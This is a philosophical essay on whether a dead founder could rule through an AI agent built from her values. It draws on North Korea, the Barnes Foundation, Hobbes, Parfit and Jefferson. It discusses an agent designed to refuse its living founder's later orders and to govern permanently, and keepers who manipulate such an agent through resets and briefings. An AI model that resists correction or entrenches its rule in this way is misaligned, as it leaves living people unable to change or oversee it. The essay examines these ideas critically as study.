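Food was probably the first problem that Kim Il Sung's teachings didn't fit. He had taught self-reliance for decades, but in 1995, after severe floods and with famine spreading, his son's government asked the United Nations for food aid. It accepted the aid and kept preaching self-reliance. A founder who wants her country to grow all its own food might expect an AI built from her values to be more consistent, but refusing foreign food during the famine would have killed more people.

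North Korea's nuclear programme shows how flexibly successors can treat a dead founder's wishes. In 2005 Kim Jong Il told a visiting South Korean minister that a nuclear-free peninsula had been the dying wish of his father, Kim Il Sung, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon the next year. In 2018, when Kim Jong Il's son Kim Jong Un wanted talks with the United States, he assured China's leader that he was committed to denuclearisation in line with the wishes of both his predecessors. The current constitution, as translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* (2026), calls the country a "responsible nuclear-weapon state". Outsiders could not check what Kim Il Sung had said in private, so his heirs could cite the wish when they wanted to negotiate and otherwise ignore it.

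Unification with the South was different, because Kim Il Sung had promoted it in public all his life. The constitution used to commit the state to seeking "national reunification" by peaceful means (Daily Sabah, *North Korea drops goal of unification with South from constitution*). Kim Jong Un decided at the end of 2023 that the two Koreas were separate, hostile states. In January 2024 his government demolished the Arch of Reunification in Pyongyang (Connor 2026, *North Korea drops reunification goal from constitution*). In March 2026 the parliament unanimously removed the goal of unification from the constitution.

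The same revision removed most of the praise for the earlier leaders. By 2016 Kim Il Sung shared his eternal status with his dead son, and the new preamble gives it to neither. Financial News' *North Korea scraps references to Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* (2026) lists other deletions, including the clause that called Kim Il Sung the founder of socialist Korea. Meanwhile, Kim Jong Un gained the power to veto laws and make members of parliament resign, according to 38 North's *Consolidating Kim’s Rule* (2026).

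One phrase survived in the preamble, which still names "Kim Il Sung–Kim Jong Ilism" as the state's only guiding ideology. The preamble also requires the state to follow the ideas and intentions of "the Leader", who is not named but in practice is presumably the living leader.

The founder's words probably did matter to some extent. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) argues that Kim used the revision to free himself from the ideological constraints of his predecessors' legacies. He would have had little need to change the old text if it had not constrained him at all. It may have made some policies awkward for almost thirty years, though that is hard to measure from outside.

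### The Barnes Foundation: pictures that had to stay

Albert Barnes filled a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, with paintings by Renoir, Matisse and many others. In 1922 he signed a detailed agreement with the foundation that would own them. It required the collection to remain in Merion after his death, with every picture where he had left it. He died in 1951.

By 2002 the foundation was short of money, although some valued its art at $6.5 billion to $30 billion, according to JURIST's *Judge authorizes major art collection move to downtown Philadelphia* (2004). Its trustees asked a county court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board from five members to fifteen, neither of which Barnes's terms allowed.

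A trust binds its trustees to the terms laid down by its creator, the *settlor*. The trustees can't rewrite those terms themselves, but they can ask a court to. Under the *doctrine of deviation*, the court may change how the trustees pursue the settlor's purpose if, because of circumstances the settlor didn't foresee, following the terms would defeat or seriously damage that purpose. Another doctrine, *cy-près* (roughly, "as near as possible"), applies when a charitable trust's purpose itself has become impossible or impracticable. Suppose a donor pays for a hospital to treat one disease in one building. If the building became unsafe, the court could use deviation to let the hospital move. If doctors eradicated the disease, the court could use cy-près to redirect the money to treating a similar disease.

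Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* quotes a Pennsylvania court's description of the judge's task. The judge looks back to the settlor's mind "to determine what he would have done" in conditions he had not anticipated. Aristotle's test for correcting a law is nearly the same.

Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* reports that in January 2004 the judge, Stanley Ott, ruled that he might allow the move if it proved to be the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. He told the trustees to study whether the move made financial sense and to find out how much they could raise by selling Ker-Feal, a country property, and art that was not on display. Museums generally think it unethical to sell art to pay running costs, but Ott said the donor's expressed wishes might have to come first. In December he concluded that sales probably wouldn't save the foundation and approved the move.

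His method is a good model for a successor agent. He looked for the smallest change that would solve the problem and made the people who wanted the change pay for evidence about the alternatives.

But the emergency was partly a matter of choice. Three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the collection moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). They could have offered the money to keep it in Merion, and Barnes's terms might then have been practicable. In *The Barnes Foundation rulings (Part 2)*, the critic Zaller argues that a coalition of political, commercial and philanthropic interests had in effect taken charge of the foundation. If a founder's agent bends a rule whenever it becomes too hard to keep, outsiders have a similar reason to create the difficulty. A hostile neighbour, for example, could offer grain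 during a famine on condition that soldiers come to guard it.

The case also depended on who was allowed to argue. In Pennsylvania the attorney general is supposed to protect the public's interest in charitable trusts, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Ott rebuked a deputy attorney general for "cheerleading" for the trustees' plans. Opponents of the move, including the county's commissioners, later asked Ott to reconsider. Time reported that he dismissed their petitions for lack of legal standing, without addressing the substance. He turned down another attempt in 2011. A founder who leaves power to an AI would have to decide who, if anyone, could formally complain that it had departed from her wishes, and who would hear the complaint.

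The new museum opened in May 2012, five miles from the old one. Its architects reproduced the original rooms, and the pictures hang as Barnes arranged them. He got most of what he wanted if he cared mainly about how visitors saw the paintings together, but not if he cared about Merion or about keeping Philadelphia's establishment away from his collection. His documents could not settle which mattered more, because they gave no instructions for what to do if the foundation had to choose between moving and going broke.

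### Jobs's advice to Cook

Tim Cook, who succeeded Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs as chief executive, told staff at a memorial for Jobs in October 2011 that Jobs had advised him never to ask what Jobs would do, and to "just do what's right". Cook later explained that Jobs had seen what happened at Disney after Walt Disney died, when people sat in meetings discussing what Walt would have done.

Jobs mocked the idea of a stylus for the iPhone in 2007, but Apple later sold one for its tablets. Under a corporate version of the Two Whatevers, managers might have spent months arguing over whether his remark covered tablets.

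The account comes from Cook, and the advice freed him to run the company his own way, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. The advice suited Jobs better than it would suit the founder, because he had picked Cook and trusted his judgment, while she trusts none of her possible heirs. Her commitments are also so particular that a successor who simply did what was right might not share them, and might see nothing wrong with importing wheat.

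### Who gained, and what lasted

Only one of the three dead founders wrote the rule that was supposed to bind his successors:

| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who decided when it didn't fit | What lasted | What went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Writers working for Mao's successors | Party leaders, increasingly Deng | Mao's prestige and the name of his doctrine | Class struggle as the Party's main task |
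| North Korea | Kim Jong Il, by the official account | The ruling Kim | The name of the ideology | The eternal presidency and the goal of unification |
| Barnes Foundation | Barnes | A county judge, at the trustees' request | The arrangement of the pictures | The site and the small board |

In China and North Korea, living politicians chose to bind themselves to a dead man's authority because it protected them while their own authority was weak. They loosened the rule when they no longer needed it. These two cases are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if Mao or Kim had designed a system to enforce his own wishes. The Barnes case is closer to that situation, and its original terms held the longest. Ott allowed the move 53 years after Barnes's death. The terms may have lasted partly because the trustees needed permission from an outside court, while Chinese and North Korean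 leaders did not.

The people who interpreted the founder's words gained power in all three cases. Deng replaced Hua as China's most powerful leader, though the argument about Mao was only one of many reasons. Kim Jong Il decided what his father's instructions were. At the Barnes Foundation, enlarging the board changed who would interpret Barnes's wishes. These interpreters were clearly not neutral, though whether such interpreters are the real rulers is a separate question.

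In China and North Korea, the founder's words also outlasted his policies. Successors lose almost nothing by keeping a founder's name, and it pleases people who still revere him, but keeping a bad policy can do great harm. The founder's agent could likewise keep announcing her ban while whom it counts as a soldier changed, so her developers should check what it does at the border as well as whether it still quotes the ban.

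### Why an AI agent might behave differently

The interpreters had their own interests. Deng wanted his job back, the Kims wanted to stay in power, and the trustees needed money. An agent that had the founder's values and no wish for office would lack these motives. But those interests sometimes led to good results. Chinese officials who had suffered under Mao had strong personal reasons to abandon the Cultural Revolution, and an agent without such reasons might have continued it. A founder may still prefer the agent because she wants loyalty to her values, but her people might not.

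None of the successors could consult the founder either. They had speeches, remembered conversations and documents that Mao, Kim Il Sung and Barnes had never tested against the cases that later caused trouble. Questioning the founder at length, as proposed, would have helped most with Barnes, who could have said whether he would rather see his gallery move or close. It would have helped less in North Korea, where the heirs already had a fairly clear public record of the founder's position on unification, which Kim Jong Un chose to abandon.

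Three chosen cases cannot show how often such arrangements fail. Even if the three founders had been picked at random and successors had abandoned part of each one's instructions, the true rate could be far below 100%. A rate of 37% would produce three such results about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These cases were not picked at random, and they are well known largely because the successors broke or rewrote the rules. Trustees who follow a dead donor's instructions for a century rarely make the news. A fair estimate would need a list of founders' instructions compiled without regard to how they turned out, and court records of old charitable trusts would be a sensible place to start.

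## Would the founder be ruling?

Nobody thinks that Mao and Kim Il Sung went on ruling through the heirs who spoke for them. The founder may still hope to rule through her agent, since it would have no ambitions of its own and would work from a detailed record of her mind. But "she rules through it" could mean that she caused the agent's rule, authorised it, survives in the agent, or still holds authority over the country.

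A woman leaves money in her will to trustees for a village school. She caused the school to exist and authorised the trustees to run it, but she doesn't live on in it, and she can't dismiss a bad teacher they hire. People might reasonably call it her school, but nobody would say she is running it.

The founder would almost certainly be a cause of how the agent rules, but that does little to show that she would be ruling. An assassin whose crime turns a kingdom into a republic has caused the republic but doesn't govern it. The founder's influence would be more specific than the assassin's, because the agent would rule differently if she had valued different things. A composer has this kind of influence over a performance, but it doesn't let her change the tempo while the musicians are playing.

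### Whose acts they would be

Thomas Hobbes sets out a theory of authorisation in the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* of *Leviathan* (1651). He calls someone who speaks or acts for another person an *actor*, and the person who owns those words and acts their *author*. An ambassador who signs a treaty within his instructions binds his king as if the king had signed it. If the ambassador exceeds his instructions, the king is not bound, and if he only pretended to have authority, the ambassador alone is bound.

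On this account, when the agent turned away a foreign division three hundred years after the founder's death, the refusal would be the founder's, and so would some of the blame. Hobbes held that if an actor has promised to obey and the author then orders something wrong, it is the author who does wrong. That is one answer to who is responsible for the agent's crimes, but it isn't very useful once the author is dead.

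How many of the AI's acts would count as the founder's depends on what she told it to do. If she told it only to turn foreign soldiers away at the border, and it mined the border provinces, she could have disowned the mines. If she told it to decide as it thought she would have decided, its honest mistakes would be hers too, just as someone who sends a friend to buy a good horse has to pay for a bad one he chose in good faith. A broad commission therefore makes more of the AI's acts hers, but she has decided less about each of them. Three centuries of policy could count as hers even if she never had an opinion on most of it.

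Hobbes thought that a ruler is an actor, and that each subject is the author of the ruler's actions because he has authorised the ruler to act for him. In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, he allows a monarch to choose any successor by will, even a foreigner. He calls succession an "artificial eternity of life", but he means the life of the state, which continues after the monarch dies. If the founder's choice of an AI were valid on these terms, the AI would act in the name of the citizens living under it, and its actions would be theirs, not the founder's.

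Hobbes also argues, in *Of Civil Laws*, that the lawgiver is whoever has the authority by which old laws "now continue to be laws", even if somebody else wrote them. When a conqueror lets a defeated people keep their old laws, those laws become the conqueror's. An ancient custom is law only because the present sovereign consents to it by staying silent.

A dead founder's silence can't show consent, because she can no longer object. On Hobbes's account, her specification would be law three hundred years later by the authority of whoever could repeal it and didn't. The lawgiver would be the agent if it could rewrite the specification but never wanted to, or the agent's keepers if they could retrain it. If nobody could change the specification, it is hard to say who the lawgiver would be, because Hobbes assumed that there is always a sovereign with the power of repeal.

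So while the founder is alive and can withdraw the agent's commission, she is both the author of its acts and the country's lawgiver. When she dies, she loses the power to withdraw it and therefore her claim to be the lawgiver, though she could still be the author of its acts.

Hobbes thought that people can represent some things that can't authorise anybody. Ancient states appointed officers to speak for their gods and to hold land in the gods' names. Hobbes thought that these gods were nothing, and that the officers' authority came entirely from the state. A dead founder has a better claim to have authorised someone, because she did once exist and give instructions. But an agent that issued new decrees in her name, on matters she never considered, would be acting much as those officers did.

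### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish a *delegate*, who follows the expressed preferences of the people represented, from a *trustee*, who follows their own understanding of what is best (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Representation*). If the founder had said she wanted the port closed to foreign ships and a famine then came, a delegate would keep the port closed, while a trustee might open it.

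The founder wants the AI to be her delegate, but a delegate needs instructions, and hers stop when she dies. After that the AI has to use judgment, as a trustee does, though she would want it to judge by her standards rather than its own.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought that representatives must be free to act against the wishes of the people they represent, but that those people must remain able to authorise them and hold them to account. She would judge a disobedient representative largely by the reasons it gave. The founder's agent might have excellent reasons for opening the port, but once the founder was dead, she could neither hear nor reject them. By Pitkin's standard, the agent would represent the founder only while she was alive and able to dismiss it.

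Other theorists require less of a representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge argues that people can choose a representative who already wants what they want, and then have less need to monitor and punish. The founder's plan is very close to this, except that voters who choose badly can choose again at the next election, and she gets only one choice. Andrew Rehfeld's theory requires only that the relevant audience accept someone as a representative. The agent would meet that condition if officials and foreign governments treated its orders as hers, but an impostor who had fooled them would meet it too.

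A representative can also represent something other than a person. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, reads the politician Edmund Burke as holding that representatives speak for interests with an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On this view, a member of parliament could speak for the farming interest, whatever particular farmers wanted. The agent might likewise speak for the old religion and for home-grown food. After the founder's death, it is probably most accurate to say that the agent represents these interests rather than the founder.

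### Whether she would survive in the agent

The founder might say that she needs no representative because the agent would be her. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, tests such claims with an imagined machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, then builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people think he has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died and a copy has taken his place.

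Parfit thinks they disagree about words. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he compares a person's continued existence to a copse. Somebody who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill learns nothing more about the hill when told that there is a copse on it. Similarly, once we know how a person today is related to a person tomorrow, there is no further fact about whether they are the same person. The relation may be physical, or it may be *psychological continuity*, which includes memory and the persistence of desires and intentions. Parfit thinks that most of what matters in survival is psychological, and that it is partly a matter of degree. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, notes that in Parfit's view any cause of psychological continuity will do, so being made by a machine would not count against a copy.

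A brain emulation would be a fairly strong candidate by this standard. If it worked, it would have the founder's intentions and memories, including memories she never shared. A behavioural model would have only what was recorded. It could use her diary to describe the day she took power, as a biographer could, but it wouldn't remember that day. Parfit imagines his replica offering to finish the book he is writing, since the replica has all his drafts and intentions. A behavioural model could work from the founder's drafts, but it would have to guess at her intentions.

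An AI model of the founder would have gaps, which developers' assumptions or stereotypes would fill. Parfit describes a range of cases in which a machine replaces more and more of him, until the result is a replica of the film star Greta Garbo. There is no sharp point at which he stops existing. A model that was partly the founder and partly a typical elderly head of state would fall somewhere along such a range.

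A rival view is more favourable to behavioural models. *Parfit on Personal Identity* (2016) suggests that psychological similarity matters, rather than continuity. The agent would then only need to resemble the founder, however it came to do so. But she would then also survive to some extent in any stranger who happened to think as she did, which few people would find very comforting.

Brunet distinguishes whether a copy behaves like a particular person from whether it is an individual with something of its own to lose. An agent that its keepers can restore after any blunder might give the same answers as the founder and still not be an individual in this sense. Nobody knows whether it would have experiences either. Parfit thinks this is more than a question about words, because a creature in pain really is different from a machine that merely writhes. A founder who hoped to go on living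 would gain nothing from an accurate agent with no inner life.

### Several copies with one office

The agent would probably run as many copies, which is a problem for the view that the agent is the founder. In another of Parfit's cases, surgeons put half of his brain into each of his two brothers' bodies, and both of the resulting people remember his life and have his character. He can't be one of them rather than the other, because nothing distinguishes them, and he could hardly be both, since they could play tennis against each other. Yet he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted, so he asks how "a double success" could be a failure, and concludes that identity is not what matters.

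That may be right about survival, but a government can't work that way. Suppose that after an earthquake, the copy commanding the founder's army refuses entry to foreign engineers, while the copy running the relief effort admits them. Both copies are equally like her. Hobbes warned that when two actors represent the same people and oppose each other, they divide a power that must stay whole if there is to be peace.

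If copies of the AI disagreed, the country would need a rule about which one prevails, such as giving a central interpreter the final say. The winning copy's authority would then come from that rule, not from its likeness to the founder, because the losing copy would be just as much like her. This would be true even if she survived in all the copies.

### A founder who changes her mind

Suppose the founder makes the agent at fifty. By seventy she has come to trust the neighbouring country, and she orders the agent to let that country's soldiers in. The agent refuses, as she designed it to.

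In one version of Parfit's story, a new scanner records him without destroying him, so he can talk to his replica on Mars by video. Parfit concludes that the replica is somebody else because the two can hold a conversation. The founder can argue with her agent, so it is not her either. It would be strange if the agent became her when she died, since nothing about it would have changed.

The agent might still be closer to who the founder was at fifty than she is now. Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that when the psychological connections across a life are weak, past commitments may bind less, because the later self is in a way a different self. His example is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit great estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never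 to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it, but she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

The agent is in the same position as the nobleman's wife, and a founder who fears changing her mind will probably find the story attractive. But if the founder at seventy is different enough to no longer have a say, then at fifty she was binding somebody else. She was also committing a whole country, most of whose people made no promise to anyone, while the nobleman was giving away his own land.

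Hobbes says that nobody can be bound to himself, because whoever can bind can also release. A sovereign who can repeal a law whenever she likes is therefore already free of it. The founder at seventy can't repeal the ban, because the agent refuses, so by Hobbes's reasoning she stopped being sovereign the day she handed over power and became one of the agent's subjects.

This is a little too strict as a general rule. A president who can't break the constitution still governs, even if she helped write it. But a constitution usually leaves living people some way to amend it. If no one alive can lift the ban on soldiers, then no one alive, including the founder, is ruling on that subject.

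The founder has to decide at the handover whether to keep the power to overrule the agent. If she keeps it, she rules until she dies but has no protection from her future self. Giving it up provides that protection but ends her rule immediately. She could compromise by requiring herself to repeat an order every month for two years before the agent obeys. That would guard against panic and flattery, but not against a lasting change of heart.

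MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests that future technology may let people choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, so that a religious zealot could make himself certain of his faith for ever. The founder could then take the more drastic step of fixing her own commitments on the day of the snapshot. She and the agent would not disagree about those commitments, and she could safely keep her power to overrule it. Fixing them in herself would also achieve much of what she had planned to use the agent for.

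### What the living owe the dead

The founder may still have some claim on the living after she dies. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people's interests can outlive them. If someone cared all her life about her good name, a lie about her at her funeral damages something she had a stake in, even though she never hears it.

The obvious objection to the idea that the dead can be harmed is that there is no longer anyone to harm. Feinberg came to accept George Pitcher's answer that the victim is the person who was once alive. Pitcher meant that a later event can make something true of that person without changing the past. If the world were destroyed during the next president's term, that would make the present president the second-to-last, without causing any change in that president. In the same way, if the country admits foreign soldiers a century after the founder's death, it becomes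 true that she spent her life on a project that would fail.

Ernest Partridge rejected this. In his view, interests belong to beings who can care about something, and when a person stops existing, so do her interests. He still thought people should keep promises to the dead, but for the sake of the living. Everyone has projects that will outlast them, and can pursue those projects with more confidence in a society that respects wills.

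Partridge's argument supports ordinary wills much better than it supports the founder's. Most people will leave something behind and would like others to respect their wishes about it, so they gain from the practice of honoring wills. But hardly anyone will leave instructions for governing a country, so the founder's citizens would bear the whole burden of obeying dead rulers, and almost none of them could ever benefit in turn.

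Even if Feinberg and Pitcher are right that the founder can be harmed after her death, it doesn't follow that she still has authority over her people. An infant has interests that adults must take seriously, but that doesn't give the infant authority over them. Her people would have a reason to consider her wishes before they admit the soldiers, but they would also have to consider everybody who might starve if the soldiers were kept out.

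### Nineteen years

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson denies that the dead have any authority. He thinks it self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not use it up or restrict how later generations use it. When a man dies, he argues, his land goes back to society. If his heir or creditor gets it, that is only because living people have made a law allowing it, and they could have made a different one.

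Jefferson then calculates how long a law can last. He uses a table of mortality to work out that half of the people over 21 at any given time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who could have agreed to the law are gone. He concludes that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

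People live longer now, which would lengthen Jefferson's 19-year term without affecting his argument. By his figure, an agent that ruled for 300 years would rule for almost sixteen terms with a mandate for only the first. Jefferson also assumed that a majority had made the law. The founder's commitments were hers alone, so unless her citizens had agreed to them, she would not have had a mandate even for the first 19 years.

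Jefferson considers the reply that later generations are free because they can always repeal an old law. He thinks the power to repeal is not enough, since factions, bribery and unfair representation can keep a law in place after most people have turned against it. The founder's agent would not allow repeal at all, so it would leave later generations even less free than the arrangement he thought inadequate.

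In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the living inherit both the earth and the improvements the dead made to it, and that anyone who benefits from an improvement should carry out the wishes that came with it. He thought a debt incurred to repel a conquest could fairly pass to descendants who would have suffered under the conqueror. But he held that the living should not owe more than they received.

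If the founder drained marshes to make farmland that still feeds the country, the people who eat its wheat may well owe it to her to maintain the drains. She could argue that they also owe her something because her ban kept the country independent. But these obligations are limited, and people can finish meeting them. It is hard to see how any gift could be large enough to oblige every later generation to obey her.

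Madison also feared that if all laws lapsed together, property rights would collapse, factions would fight over what came next, and there might be no government in the meantime. He preferred the usual doctrine that people give *tacit assent* to old laws, which we may infer when nobody objects. This view is more practical, and it gives the founder her best hope of ruling legitimately after her death. If her people could change the regime and chose to keep it, the agent would act with their authority.

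People's approval could show that the founder's rule was legitimate only if they were able to object. An agent that ran the schools and the police could make sure nobody did. MacAskill expects that a future dictator's population would sincerely endorse the regime, because the regime would have designed most of those people and chosen their preferences. Such approval would be very little evidence of legitimacy, since the founder would in effect have created it herself.

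An agent with a limited term would avoid much of this. Brunet describes a partial copy of a person that has one task and a limited lifespan, and leaves a short testament when it ends. The founder could appoint such an agent for 19 years, after which her people could read its testament and decide whether to appoint another. Jefferson might have accepted that, but the founder probably would not, because it gives her people the final decision, which she built the agent to avoid.

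### The people who look after the agent

Whatever authority the founder gives the agent, people would have to guard its stored copies, write the summaries that brief each fresh copy, and decide when to order a reset. By Hobbes's account of limited kings, these people might be the real rulers, because a king is not sovereign if somebody else has the power to limit him. The kings of Sparta led its armies, but the ephors, the officials who could restrain them, were sovereign. Likewise, if an assembly may choose the next king when an elected one dies, it was sovereign all along. By this reasoning, whoever may replace the agent with a newer version already rules the country.

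This seems too quick. An electrician who could cut off a parliament's electricity doesn't govern, because he can stop it from working but can't make it pass the laws he wants. The people who store the agent's copies are mostly in this position. They could destroy the agent or threaten to, which is a serious power, but they couldn't easily use that power to decide who gets the temples.

Briefing the agent gives officials much finer control, since a summary can make foreign troops sound like harbour staff. Resetting it can give them nearly as much control, even if every briefing is honest and the agent writes every ruling itself. Suppose a request to admit foreign military advisers is a borderline case, and fresh copies approve it 30% of the time because of small differences in how each one reasons. An official who can quietly reset the agent and ask again has an 83% chance of getting at least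 one approval in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), and a 97% chance in ten.

A permanent public log of every reset would make this trick much harder, as long as the rules said in advance which answer counted. The founder could also forbid anyone who writes briefings from ordering resets. But she would then depend on the people who keep the log, and on whoever punishes them for altering it.

The nearest historical parallel is a child king. Hobbes says that others govern by the child's right and in his name, and he advises choosing those who most want the child's authority to last and would gain least from his death. The agent would likewise need keepers who would lose their posts if it lost power but have nothing to gain from any particular ruling. Such people will be hard to find, because anyone whose living depends on the agent's authority has a reason to prefer rulings that keep them comfortable.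 A child king can also dismiss his guardians once he grows up, but an agent that starts afresh each time will always need somebody to tell it what has happened.

The keepers are only clerks if they brief the agent fairly and accept its first answer. But if they keep asking until they get the answer they want, they are governing in the founder's name, much as Hobbes says that a crafty interpreter of the law "becomes the legislator". The citizens might find it very difficult to tell which was happening.

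Copies of the agent could do all this work themselves, with machines guarding the vaults. That would take power from the human keepers, but it would not return any to the founder. Hobbes says that a judge who follows the reason behind a law gives the sovereign's sentence, and that a judge who doesn't gives his own. When the founder's reasons settled a case, the agent could fairly claim to be giving her ruling. But her values would leave some cases open. Hobbes thought that only a lawgiver can resolve those, by choosing a new purpose, so an agent that did this would itself be making law.

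### The ghosts of Madison and Hamilton

MacAskill compared reloading the original AGI to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, about the US Constitution. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay, adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive", which matters greatly to who rules.

If the ghosts only gave evidence, living judges could listen to them and then decide. Hobbes offers a good reason to listen. He thought that no one can understand a written law well without knowing its purpose, and that the lawgiver knows this best. But knowing best what a law means doesn't give someone the right to command the people who live under it. If the ghosts' views were decisive, the ghosts would hold the court's power, and since they would never die, no president could replace them.

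A founder may answer the same question differently at different times. Hamilton proposed a national bank in December 1790, and early in 1791 Madison argued in Congress that the Constitution did not allow one. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating another national bank, because he had come to think that long public acceptance had settled the question. Anyone who wanted to decide a case as Madison would have to choose between his views in 1791 and in 1816, and that choice could decide the case. The founder makes this choice for her AI when she picks the day on which her values are recorded.

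It is also unclear whether Madison would have wanted the job. In his reply to Jefferson, he defended old constitutions by arguing that living people tacitly assent to them. He did not appeal to the framers' continuing authority. A faithful copy of him might tell the court that the living should answer its questions.

The ghosts would also speak only when summoned, so the people who chose the questions would decide which parts of the Constitution they discussed. Those people could let a doubtful practice continue for decades by not asking about it. MacAskill's AGI could avoid this if it ran the country directly, because it could then raise questions itself, but not if it worked only as a court of appeal.

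### For whom the values are enough

MacAskill could answer that little of this matters. He says he focuses on whether values persist, which he considers much more important than whether "some particular individual or regime" does. This is surely right for his purpose. Someone who wants to know how the next million years will go needs to know what the powerful will value, not whether one of them is really Stalin.

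Parfit's work suggests that whether she survives needn't matter much to the founder either. If survival consists only of certain relations, with no deep fact beyond them, it would be odd for her to care more about survival than about those relations. She might accept an emulation on these grounds, but she would have less reason to accept a behavioural model, because Parfit thinks psychological connections matter and the model would have few of them with her.

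The founder could find out what she wants by imagining that a stranger who has never heard of her is about to set up the same regime she plans. The country would feed itself, honour the old religion and keep out foreign soldiers for as long as it would under her own agent. If she would be just as happy with that, she cares about outcomes. She then has no reason to mind whether she rules, or even whether she caused any of it, and needs to worry only about fidelity. She should also be willing to choose sincere heirs or a good constitution over the agent if they would keep her commitments better.

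If she would feel cheated, she wants something else. She may want the regime to be her work, in which case causing and authorising it could be enough, as it is for the woman who left money for a school. Or she may want to rule, which means hearing what has happened, deciding what to do, and having people obey. A behavioural model can't give her that, however well it predicts her. An emulation might, if it would be her and its keepers served it honestly, but it could also change its mind.

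The founder's citizens have a different interest in the answer. If the agent shares her values, their lives may be much the same whether or not she can be said to rule through it. But people who live under a bad law want to know whom they can ask to change it. Here they could petition the agent, which would refuse, or the keepers, who would say they only look after the machines.
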